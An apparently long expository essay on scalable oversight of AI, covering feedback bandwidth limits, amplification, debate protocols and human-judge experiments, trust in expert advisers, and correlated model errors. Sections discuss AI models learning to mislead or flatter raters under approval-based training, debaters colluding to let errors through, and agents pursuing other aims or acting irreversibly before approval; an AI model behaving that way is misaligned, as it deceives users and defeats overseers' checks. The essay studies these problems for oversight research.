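- ε is the most that the right action can lose, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- Δ is the least extra loss from an action that doesn't suit the target.
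- C is the capacity of the channel, the most information about the target that the feedback can carry on average. The narrower of the two steps limits it.
- log 2 is one bit, an allowance that comes from Fano's inequality, the standard theorem that links remaining uncertainty to the chance of error.

Cao uses natural logarithms, but logarithms to base 2 give the same answer as long as C is in bits. Suppose there are 2²⁰ possible targets, or about a million, and the feedback carries 10 bits. Let the right action lose nothing and every other action fail completely, so that ε = 0 and Δ = 1. Then

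risk ≥ 1 × (1 − (10 + 1)/20) = 0.45.

The system needs 20 bits to identify the target and gets only 10, so it must fail at least 45 per cent of the time. The failure rate could be much higher. If the feedback is always a string of ten ones and zeros, about a thousand targets remain possible, and the system will be wrong 99.9 per cent of the time. If the feedback instead identified the target in half of all cases and revealed nothing in the rest, it would also carry 10 bits on average, but the system would fail about half the time. To reduce the failure rate to 5 per cent, the channel would have to carry at least 18 bits.

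The minimum risk is lower when a wrong answer can be partly right. Ten items can be ranked in about 2²¹·⁸ ways. If the loss is the share of pairs in the wrong order, Δ is 1/45, because two rankings may differ in only one of the 45 pairs. With the same 10 bits, the formula gives a minimum risk of about 0.01. Applying it to a smaller set of very different rankings might give a higher minimum.

### Do many labels add up?

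Cao concludes that more labels can't get a system past this limit if the capacity and the set of targets stay fixed. This is because the system in the model acts on one piece of feedback about one target. Even in a whole dataset, each label comes with a newly drawn target, so the system gets only one hint about each target drawn.

Much real feedback is about lasting wishes, such as a person's views on privacy, which change little from day to day, or the nearly universal wish not to be poisoned. When many labels concern the same target and each adds something new, their information accumulates. Suppose each label is a yes or a no that carries one bit. With the million targets above, the minimum risk is 0.9 after one label and 0.45 after ten, and it disappears after nineteen. Twenty well-chosen labels identify the target exactly, as in the game of twenty questions.

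Information stops accumulating when the person has nothing more to reveal. A thousand labels that repeat one judgement can't contain more information about the target than the judgement did. Asking again will correct an accidental error but not a misunderstanding. Cao argues that once a system has learned all it can about people's wishes through the channel, further training fits the channel's quirks. If raters tend to reward agreement, this might help explain sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with and flatter their users. This account is plausible, but Cao hasn't measured the capacity of any actual group of raters.

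The bound also assumes that all M targets are equally likely and that the context gives no information about which is right. But a language model trained on a large part of what people have written has much more information than that. If an engineer asks for a faster payment page, for example, the model can safely rule out targets in which customers are charged more than once. If such information rules out all but 2¹² of the million targets, the minimum risk with 10 bits of feedback falls from 0.45 to 1 − 11/12, or about 0.08. With 2¹¹ targets left, it falls to zero.

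So the bound is a serious obstacle only when very many possibilities remain, and nobody knows how many remain for a real model and user. Prior knowledge probably helps least with wishes that are new, unusual or private, since people have written least about those. It can also do harm, because a system that has wrongly ruled out what the person wants will not find it, however many bits the person uses to choose among the rest.

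### Why short instructions work, and when they don't

In the essay on intelligence-amplifiers, Ashby wants to telephone a plumber and knows only two, Brown and Green. Choosing Green takes one bit. A secretary then finds Green's number among the 50,000 others in the directory, which takes 15.6 bits. The directory supplies the other 14.6 bits. Shared knowledge does the same in conversation: "Ring Green" is enough if Ashby and the secretary both know that a pipe is leaking, that Green mends pipes, and that the matter is urgent.

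Shared context can therefore take the place of bandwidth, but short messages are also easy to misread without anyone noticing. In a long message, one part may reveal that the reader has misunderstood another. If the secretary thinks first of Green the dentist, nothing in a two-word message corrects the mistake, and the secretary will look up the wrong number. An agent can reduce this risk by stating how it has understood an instruction before it acts. The person can read a sentence or two in a few seconds, but this helps only if the agent happens to mention the point it misunderstood.

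The problem may get harder as systems become more capable. *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (2026) models a person and an AI system that differ in how many situations they can tell apart. The minimum communication needed to get the system's meaning across to the person rises with this difference. According to the paper, this result describes the form of the relation but gives no number for any actual pair.

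A machine with no shared context will follow only the instructions it is given. Ashby's essay proposes a machine that would search for a way of organising society with fewer than 100,000 people unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and a minimum family income of £500 a year. It would reject one arrangement after another until it found one that met all three conditions. A permanent curfew might reduce violent crime, and none of the conditions rules it out. A human official would know without being told that a curfew wasn't what people had in mind.

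An agent may also lose context it once had. Wang and colleagues describe goal drift, in which the original instruction becomes a smaller part of the text an agent works from as results and error messages pile up. The agent then starts to satisfy whatever the recent text seems to require. They recommend repeating the instruction to the agent at intervals, which takes none of the person's time, and asking a person when the goal repeatedly proves unworkable.

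None of this helps if the listener has other aims. A secretary who gets a commission from Brown may understand "Ring Green" perfectly and ring Brown anyway. A longer instruction wouldn't change that. Cao's formula gives a minimum only for failures that come from missing information, so it doesn't cover this case. A system that knew exactly what people wanted and pursued something else could fail every time, even where the formula gives a minimum of zero.

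### Specifying, vetoing and detecting

How much bandwidth an overseer needs depends on what they are trying to do. Specifying a goal can take very little. Ashby imagines searching for one atom among the roughly 10⁷³ he estimates are in the visible universe. Testing a million atoms a second would take so many centuries that the number wouldn't fit across his page. Asking once a second which half of the remaining atoms contains the right one would take just over four minutes, because about 243 halvings are enough. A person can also set a goal slowly, and needs to set it again only when it changes.

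Good halving questions are easiest to find when a choice has parts that a person can settle separately. Ashby's essay gives the example of a problem with 1,000 components and 100 options for each. If each component can be tested independently, there are 100,000 tests, which take a little over a day at one per second, but if only whole combinations can be tested, there are 100¹⁰⁰⁰. Designing a secure, fast and cheap payment system is somewhere in between, because a decision about security also affects speed and cost.

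Vetoing an action takes at most one bit, but the veto has to arrive in time. An agent that asks for approval only after an irreversible step is merely notifying the person, according to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026). A reviewer also needs time to assess the evidence, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out. If 50 agents each propose an action every ten seconds, the reviewer receives 18,000 proposals an hour. A person who needs half a minute to judge each one can review 120 of them, or 0.7 per cent.

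Approving whole plans saves time, and developers use plans as a stand-in for the work, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). But someone who approves a plan to tidy up old files won't see that one of the commands names the wrong folder. Vetoes are also a slow way to specify a goal, so they work best when almost everything an agent proposes is acceptable. If only one plan in a million is acceptable and a person can only reject plans one at a time, they should expect to reject about a million, when twenty yes-or-no questions that each halve the options would have been enough.

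People can avoid some of this by forbidding certain actions in advance. A rule that no agent may delete a database without a backup on another machine settles thousands of cases at once if software enforces it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends limits of this kind, with extra authorisation for actions that could have serious consequences. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that oversight in general takes away some of the autonomy that made agents worth using, and these limits do too.

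An overseer needs incoming information to detect faults. If one action in 10,000 is faulty, learning whether an action is faulty provides only about 0.0015 bits on average. A perfect alarm that watched 100,000 actions a day could therefore identify the faulty ones to the overseer using fewer than 150 bits a day on average. But the channel to the overseer can be this narrow only because the alarm has a wide channel to the agents, which it needs to examine all 100,000 actions.

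Real alarms are also imperfect. Suppose one catches all ten of the day's faulty actions but also flags 1 per cent of the sound ones. The overseer gets about 1,010 alerts, which take about 50 hours to check at three minutes each. Halving the false alarms would help as much as hiring three more people to check them. *The CASE Framework* suggests dividing the work, with each team running the whole oversight loop for its own agents within limits that the company sets. Without some such arrangement, the overseer may be unable to decide what to do and so do nothing, as Chin and colleagues describe happening to a person in charge of an assembly process too complex for them.

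## Can a person check work that is too large to read?

Each of those thousand alerts takes three minutes because the overseer has to work out whether anything is wrong. Some results are much quicker to check. On 20 July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939, and credited the AI system Claude Fable with work that led to it. Anyone who remembers some school algebra can check part of the counterexample in a few minutes.

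The conjecture is about maps that turn a few numbers into others by adding and multiplying. A map has an inverse if the output always reveals the input, which is impossible when two inputs give the same output. The Jacobian determinant measures how a map stretches space around each point. Wherever it isn't zero, inputs that lie very close together give different outputs. According to the conjecture, a map whose Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere must have an inverse. The counterexample turns x, y and z into these three numbers:

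- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, which takes a page of algebra to confirm, or a moment with the right software. To see that the map has no inverse, try two inputs. With x = 0, y = 0 and z = −1/4, the outputs are −1/4, 0 and 0. With x = 1, y = −3/2 and z = 13/2, the first output is

(−1/2)³ × 13/2 + 9/4 × (−1/2) × (−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4,

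and the other two again come to 0. Two inputs share an output, so the conjecture is false.

The mathematician Terence Tao called this an "extremely quick verification" in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new. Finding the map was much harder. A general expression of this kind has 120 coefficients, and more than 1,300 equations have to hold at once for the determinant to be constant, so Tao thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to succeed. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed the result with proof-checking software on the day of the announcement, as did others.

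People could therefore be sure that the conjecture was false before they knew why, and Tao wrote the post to explain the reason. The map comes from multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one, which gives a cubic. A typical cubic splits into such a pair in three ways, so three inputs lead to the same output. The third input here is x = −1, y = 3/2, z = 13/2. A proof that the conjecture was true would have taken much longer to check, because others would have had to follow every step.

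A city can't use a calculation like this to check whether it has planned a good railway. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the design of a complicated transit system as an example of a task that people can neither do nor judge directly. Engineers can check that the trains fit the tunnels, but it may take twenty years to find out whether people move near the stations. Even then, nobody can rerun those years with buses instead to see whether they would have served people better.

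### Splitting the work into pieces

Decomposition means splitting a task or a check into pieces small enough for one person to judge. Amplification makes an overseer more capable by giving them many AI assistants to answer subquestions. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI by *iterated* amplification, which repeats this process with better and better assistants.

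OpenAI's example is the security of a computer network. A person splits the job into three questions: how someone might attack the servers, how someone might attack the routers, and how the two kinds of attack might interact. Assistants split these questions further, until they reach ones a person can easily answer, such as whether a line in a log file looks suspicious.

Training starts with people showing a model how to answer the small questions. Then they take slightly larger questions, split them into pieces that the model can already handle, and combine its answers. The model learns to give the combined answer directly, and people repeat the process with larger questions. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes one version as repeatedly training a model to imitate a person who has access to that same model.

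If each question splits into ten, six rounds of splitting produce a million small questions. Answering them all and combining the answers would take more than 1.1 million pieces of work, far too many for one person. With a trained model, the person only has to split the question once and read ten answers. But if one piece of work in a thousand is wrong, there will be about 1,100 mistakes in total. Those may hardly matter in an estimate of average traffic, but overlooking one line in a log can let in an intruder.

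The method works only if people can do the smallest pieces and can see how to split a larger piece into smaller ones. OpenAI tested it on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network by joining shorter paths, with a simple program standing in for the person. The trained systems did about as well as systems that had learned directly from the right answers. So the training can work when the splitting is correct, but the tests didn't measure whether people can split real tasks correctly.

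*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) uses the term *factored cognition* for splitting a hard task into parts that each take a person a manageable amount of time. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* asks whether a group of people who don't know the subject could solve a mathematics textbook problem this way if each had 15 minutes with the book. One person could look up a definition, another find a similar example, and a third check a line of algebra. But recognising a similar example may require the understanding they all lack.

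Paul Christiano, who came up with the approach, has also considered overseers who see even less, so that nothing they read can mislead them. He speculated that limiting each overseer to about 10⁸ possible messages, the number of two-word phrases in a vocabulary of 10,000 words, would probably be safe. With so few messages, someone could list the overseer's response to each one in advance and use the list instead of the person. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* therefore points out that anyone who doubts that a huge collection of such lists could do a task should also doubt that these overseers could.

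Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has discussed the idea with Christiano at length, objects that people have knowledge they can't put into words and use only when they see a whole task. A translator who sees a novel two words at a time will translate it badly. Christiano accepts this and suggests the group could learn how to use outside translators safely. He is more hopeful about pictures. Someone who says a picture shows a cat can single out its pointed ears, then two lines that meet at an angle, and finally one dot that anyone can check. Christiano played three rounds of a game like this and thought the honest player could win quite easily.

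Faults that depend on several parts at once are another problem for decomposition. A payment system with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Nobody can ask about all of them, so the person who splits the task has to guess which combinations matter. In the network example, most of the difficulty may lie in working out how the attacks interact. Decomposition therefore works best when somebody already understands how the parts fit together.

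### Settling a dispute over a million entries

In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, so the judge doesn't have to know where to look for a fault. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, give the example of choosing a holiday. One system recommends Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that a faster service takes only two weeks. The judge hears the arguments that might change the decision and can ignore everything else about Alaska and Bali. The method relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

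For some questions, a judge can settle a dispute about an enormous amount of work by checking almost none of it. Suppose a ledger contains 1,048,576 payments, which add up to £52,428,800. One system, the claimant, says the total is £52,428,900. Another, the challenger, says that this is wrong. The judge has no time to add up the ledger, so they proceed as follows:

1. The claimant states a total for each half of the ledger, and the judge checks that the two totals add up to £52,428,900.
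2. If they do, at least one of them must be wrong, because the true totals add up to something else. The challenger says which.
3. The claimant splits that half into two quarters and states a total for each, and they continue in the same way.

After ten halvings they are arguing about 1,024 payments, and after twenty, about one. The claimant says this payment was £150. The judge opens the ledger and sees it was £50.

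At half a minute each, the judge's 20 additions and one payment lookup take about ten minutes. Adding up the whole ledger at two seconds a payment would take 73 eight-hour days. Spreading the extra £100 over many payments doesn't help the claimant, because it gives the challenger more errors to choose from. If the claimant's total is right, the claimant can give correct smaller totals at every step, so a false challenge ends at a payment that matches the ledger. Irving and colleagues use the same method to settle a dispute about how many prime numbers there are below some limit.

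This works because every smaller claim has a definite answer. The claim that a history textbook is fair can't be split up this way, because each chapter could be fair while the choice of chapters is not. The challenger must also be able to find the error, which here means adding up the payments itself, and must have a reason to report it. If the two systems cooperated, they could let any error through. Finally, the judge must be able to see the ledger. Irving and colleagues remark that debating how a coin landed is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. Even a correct total does not show whether the company should have made the payments.

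Debate could work in a similar way on code. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) imagine one system that writes a large code change and another that reviews it. The reviewer says that a function returns the wrong value. The first system traces the steps and cites the documentation of a library of ready-made code. The reviewer replies that the company runs a different version of the library. A person can look up the version without reading the rest of the change.

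An early experiment suggests that a judge can learn a lot from a few well-chosen details. Irving and colleagues used a simple image-recognition program as the judge and let it see only six dots of a handwritten digit. The program identified 59.4 per cent of the digits correctly when the dots were random, and 88.9 per cent when two competing systems chose them.

### How much judging the theory requires

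Irving and colleagues also worked out which problems a judge could settle by debate in principle. They assumed that the judge can do only a manageable amount of work, which roughly means that doubling the size of the problem multiplies the work by some fixed number, such as four or eight. A judge working alone can solve only problems within that limit. If someone else offers a solution, the judge can also check answers that would have been hard to find, such as the factors of a large number. With a debate, the judge can settle every problem that a computer could solve with a manageable amount of memory, however long the computer took. Computer scientists call this class PSPACE.

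The board game Go shows why an opponent helps. A novice can't tell whether a move by AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any person, is good. But the novice can let two copies of AlphaZero finish the game and see which side has more points. The outcome of one game between strong players is evidence about all the games that might have followed the move. The theorem assumes perfect debaters with unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues present it as an analogy rather than as a prediction.

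Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how many bits the judge must look at. One system writes out every step of a calculation, and the other points to a step that is wrong. Suppose there are 2²⁰ steps, about a million, and each turns two bits into one. The judge needs 20 bits to identify the disputed step and three more to see its two inputs and its output, for a total of 23. A calculation a thousand times as long would take 33. An overseer who handles 10 bits a second could read either amount in a few seconds, but only after someone had turned the question into a calculation.

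The original theory had a serious gap because the honest system might have needed an impossible amount of computation to defend the truth. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) closes this gap for many problems. In its version of debate, the honest system needs only a manageable amount of computation to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements also stays the same however long the work is. In the ledger dispute, a simple program could do the 20 additions, and a person would only need to look at one payment.

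The main example is a legal contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. A person would judge a small, fixed number of sentences, whether the contract had ten pages or a thousand. This requires the AI systems to write out a complete argument for the contract that people could in principle check, given enough time. For a large program, that would mean explaining how and why every piece works, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues note in the paper on prover-estimator debate.

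People also make mistakes when they check things, so *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) bases its guarantees on both how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. In the ledger dispute, a judge who gets one check in a hundred wrong has about a 19 per cent chance of making at least one mistake in the 21 checks. Repeating the checks would catch most of these mistakes.

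### When nobody can find the faulty step

The challenger in the ledger dispute can always find the error by adding up the payments. Suppose instead that the claimant says a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. The claimant divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. The challenger can use a standard test to learn quickly that the number isn't prime, so at least one of the ten claims must be false. But showing which one means finding a factor, and nobody knows a fast way to do that for numbers of this kind. Some widely used encryption depends on this difficulty. The challenger has to guess, and will probably lose by picking a range that contains no factor.

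This is an obfuscated argument, a wrong argument whose faulty step nobody can identify. Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020, after such arguments had appeared unplanned in debate experiments. The judge can't take the challenger's word that there is a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest challenger could say the same about any sound argument. With prime numbers, the judge could also run the standard test, but most claims have no such test.

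Brown-Cohen and colleagues address this problem by changing the challenger's job. In prover-estimator debate, the prover splits its claim into subclaims as before. The challenger, now called the estimator, says how likely each subclaim is to be true and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. They argue about that subclaim in the same way, and continue until they reach a question that a person can judge. The prover scores when it is right about the direction of an error, and scores more when the error is larger.

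Suppose the prover makes four subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither system can identify the false one. The estimator can assign each subclaim a 75 per cent chance of being true, and still judge that the argument as a whole is certain to fail. The subclaim the prover picks is probably true, in which case the estimate was only 25 percentage points too low. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the estimator will be wrong by at most about 6 points. The prover therefore gains very little by hiding the flaw. An honest prover, however, can show that its subclaims are true, and winning a later round makes up for earlier losses because later rounds count for more.

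An estimator could also defeat a sound argument by casting a little doubt on each of many subclaims. The proof therefore assumes that an honest prover can find a stable way to split the argument, so that small doubts about the parts add up to only a small doubt about the whole. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion's probability of being wrong must be at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number that should be small.

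Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that works according to two-thirds of the published studies. To overturn this majority, critics would have to discredit a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. A 5 per cent doubt about each study then leaves at most a 20 per cent doubt about the majority. In an argument with 100 steps that must all be right, ρ is 100, and a 1 per cent doubt about each step could be enough to discredit the whole argument. Many mathematical proofs are like this. A programmer can make the case for their code more stable by supplying many tests, so that little depends on any single one.

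The proof also assumes that an honest prover can answer every subclaim it makes. If either assumption fails, the method may reject a true conclusion. It still protects against false ones, because the estimator can win on average against a prover arguing for a false conclusion. The estimator needs somewhat more computing power than the prover to do this, and the amount rises so steeply with the number of subclaims in a round that each round can have only a few. Three of the paper's current authors found and corrected an error in the first version's definition of stability, and the July 2026 version includes their correction.

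### Debates before human judges

Most of the theory assumes that judges reliably get small questions right. Experimenters have tested whether people reach better verdicts after a debate, usually by comparing it with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the earlier studies. In 2022, short debates failed to help people answer questions about a text. Debates did help in 2023 and 2024, when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. In a 2024 study with AI judges that had all the information, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer directly. Some of the early benefit therefore probably came from showing judges text they hadn't seen.

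In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. Each person judged whether a claim was true before and after three rounds of questioning either two opposing AI debaters or one adviser. Carro and colleagues used less familiar scientific and technical topics, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules), and chose participants so that about half started with a false belief about the topic. In their debates, each side wrote three statements of up to 100 words, which the judges read without asking questions. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts in both studies.

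| Claims about | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |
| Science and technology | 41.3 | 57.6 | 51.3 | 48.8 |

Debate helped in both studies and a single adviser did not. In the COVID-19 study, judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6 per cent of debates, compared with 22.9 per cent of sessions with a single adviser. For sceptics, the advantage of debate over the adviser was not statistically significant.

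Judges would have made more than half of the improvement from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent if they had dropped their first opinion and tossed a coin, since guessing gives 50 per cent. A score of 57.6 per cent from about 90 judges isn't clearly better than chance. After the debate, Carro and colleagues also asked some judges a different question on the same topic, to see whether what they had learned carried over. These judges were right 58.4 per cent of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing.

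Combining judges' verdicts improved accuracy. When Carro and colleagues pooled the verdicts of small groups and gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it. Letting the judges discuss the debate made no further difference. Larger panels might do better. If judges are each right 57.6 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority of three will be right about 61 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 94 per cent. But adding judges won't correct a mistake that comes from a misconception they all share.

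The comparison with a single adviser may also make debate look better than it is, because real advisers are seldom wrong half the time. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested a more realistic adviser. They gave 192 people questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language, and let them chat with a model that answered three in four correctly. The participants knew the model was usually but not always right. Half of them first read the AI's arguments for both possible answers.

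Reading both arguments brought no significant overall benefit. Participants were right 55 per cent of the time on their own and 71 per cent after using the AI. They would have been right 75 per cent of the time if they had always accepted its answers. But those who had read both arguments did better on the questions the AI got wrong, which is when oversight matters most. The models were much weaker than today's. A stronger model can expose more errors, but it can also defend a false answer more convincingly.

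Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested how much presentation affects people's verdicts on a debate. Each of 369 people read a debate about who had committed the crime in a detective story, without reading the story itself. Changing how one side argued, but not the facts of the story, moved verdicts an average of 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was right. The researchers used only debates in which the change had already swayed at least one AI judge, so the average effect in ordinary debates may be smaller.

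Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the side telling the truth spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. Speaking order may explain the gap, but there were only four stories, and the same side always went first in each, so two of the stories may simply have been harder. A more useful clue is that judges whose explanations relied on physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for those who relied on other things, such as motive. Looking for physical evidence may make people better judges, or it may be something better judges already tend to do.

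In these debates, the judges mostly had to weigh competing arguments about the whole claim. None of the debates worked like the ledger dispute, where each step narrows the argument until the judge can look at the answer. The experiments are therefore fairly good evidence about debates that rely on persuasion, but much weaker evidence about debates that end in a simple check.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) came closer to such a check, though with AI judges. One model wrote a program or solved a logic puzzle, another criticised the answer, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Criticism helped in three of the five combinations of models. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge tended to repeat the criticism without checking it. Where criticism helped, nearly all the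 benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument had no measurable benefit. An engineer could try something similar with little effort by asking a second model for its strongest objection to a code change, then checking whether the objection is true.

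## How can a person rely on an adviser who knows more and might mislead?

An engineer who asks a second model for its strongest objection to a code change still has to understand the objection. If it concerns a weakness in the encryption, most engineers will have to take somebody's word for it. The philosopher John Hardwig thinks this can be perfectly rational. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), he lists things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He could investigate any one of them, but he doesn't have time to investigate them all, and in some cases he might fail however long he tried. For example, he struggled with first-year calculus, so he may never be able to follow the evidence for relativity.

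Hardwig argues that a person can have good reasons to believe a claim if they have good reasons to believe that someone else does. A heart patient may not understand the diagnosis but can know that the cardiologist studied hearts for years and examined the patient's. The chain can be longer, as when a family doctor recommends the cardiologist, but someone at the end of it must have the evidence. People who insisted on working everything out alone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs, so Hardwig concludes that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself". He limits this to claims for which there is evidence, so he doesn't address whether people should defer to anyone on moral questions.

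Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics paper from the early 1980s with 99 authors. The team spent about 50 person-years on equipment and another 50 on collecting data, and one of its five groups then spent 60 more analysing about a third of the results. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in their own paper was calculated.

Part of this carries over easily to an AI adviser. If an agent reports that it tested the payment system, its user can check the logs to see whether the tests ran. But Hardwig also says a layperson may refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer, is lying or is protecting colleagues. He thinks such suspicions matter less among experts, who can test a biased colleague's arguments and detect the bias. If an AI system understands a subject better than any human does, no human expert can check its arguments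 in this way for everyone else.

### When two experts disagree

Hardwig thinks a layperson faced with experts who disagree should suspend judgement unless there is some way to rank them. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman is more hopeful. He suggests that a novice look at the experts' arguments, credentials, interests, biases and track records, and at how many other experts agree with each of them.

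A novice who tries to judge experts by their arguments usually can't tell whether the premises are true or how well they support the conclusion. Goldman points out that the novice can still see whether each expert answers the other's objections. If one has an answer to every objection and the other has none, the first probably knows more. Goldman puts less weight on quick, smooth replies, because a lawyer can coach a witness to give them.

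With language models, both signs lose most of their value, because any current model can produce a prompt and fluent answer to any objection, whether or not the answer is true. The novice needs some part of the argument that they can check themselves, which debate tries to provide. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more sceptical than Goldman even about human experts. It accepts that novices have little hope of settling the issue themselves, but questions whether assessing the experts will reliably leave them with a better justified opinion.

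### Training a model to win approval

Goldman gives the common-sense advice that if only one of two experts has a reason to lie, a novice should trust the other. He cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the reports paid for by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those paid for by drug companies. He worries more about a bias that a whole field shares, since a novice who consults several experts in the field will hear the same bias from all of them.

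AI advisers may have such a bias because of how developers train them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training then makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. This favors answers that look right to the rater, even if they contain mistakes the rater missed.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how training on human approval affects small, now old, models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer to questions about long passages, and ten students ten minutes to judge each computer program. The students usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so as a stand-in for human approval, the training rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests available.

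People approved of the models' work more often after the models were trained, by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the work was hardly more correct. In one of the reading experiments, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41 to 65 per cent. The trained models supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read.

These figures now look unreliable. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. They say their re-test isn't comprehensive, and they accept that training on approval gives models an incentive to mislead and that this has happened in products trained on user feedback. In April 2025,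 for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively, and partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Other studies support the general worry. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF. Afterwards, more than 80 per cent of its responses got the top satisfaction rating. On one benchmark, it also produced more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with literally true statements). Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in 2025 that people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were in the right. They also trusted that model more and rated its answers more highly, so training on their ratings would have rewarded the flattery.

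The same year, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published experiments on political persuasion with nearly 77,000 people and 19 models. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Some of the models had been trained specifically to persuade, so the experiments don't show that ordinary training has this effect. But a developer can make a model both more convincing and less accurate, and a novice who judges it only by its arguments would then trust it more.

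### Agreement between models

A second opinion helps only if it could have differed from the first. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Even if the guru is usually right, the agreement of a thousand followers adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion.

Suppose that adviser A approves 90 per cent of safe designs, but also 30 per cent of unsafe ones. Its approval is three times as likely when a design is safe, so someone who began with even odds should now think it 75 per cent likely that the design is safe. If adviser B approves too, the odds change by a further factor of

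P(B approves | A approves, design is safe) / P(B approves | A approves, design is unsafe).

If B is as good as A and makes its mistakes independently, this factor is also three, and the probability rises to 90 per cent. If B copies A, or agrees with A four times in five whether or not the design is safe, the factor is one and the probability stays at 75 per cent.

Two AI models may behave like this without either consulting the other, since their developers trained them on much of the same text and in similar ways. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even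 those from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three leading companies, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

Voting can't correct mistakes that most of the voters share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right. The majority was right on only 84.3 per cent, worse than the best single model's 90.5 per cent.

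Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, works out how many independent votes a panel is worth. If *k* judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, the number is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

Kohli tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence follows from another, taking the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The models had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similar models could not raise that above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time. People disagreed on many of the examples, so some of the models' shared errors may have been defensible readings.

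Asking one model the same question repeatedly is no better. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, collected 50 answers to each question. In one set of results on hard science questions, the model gave the same answer at least 80 per cent of the time on 77 per cent of the questions, and for almost half of those questions that answer was wrong.

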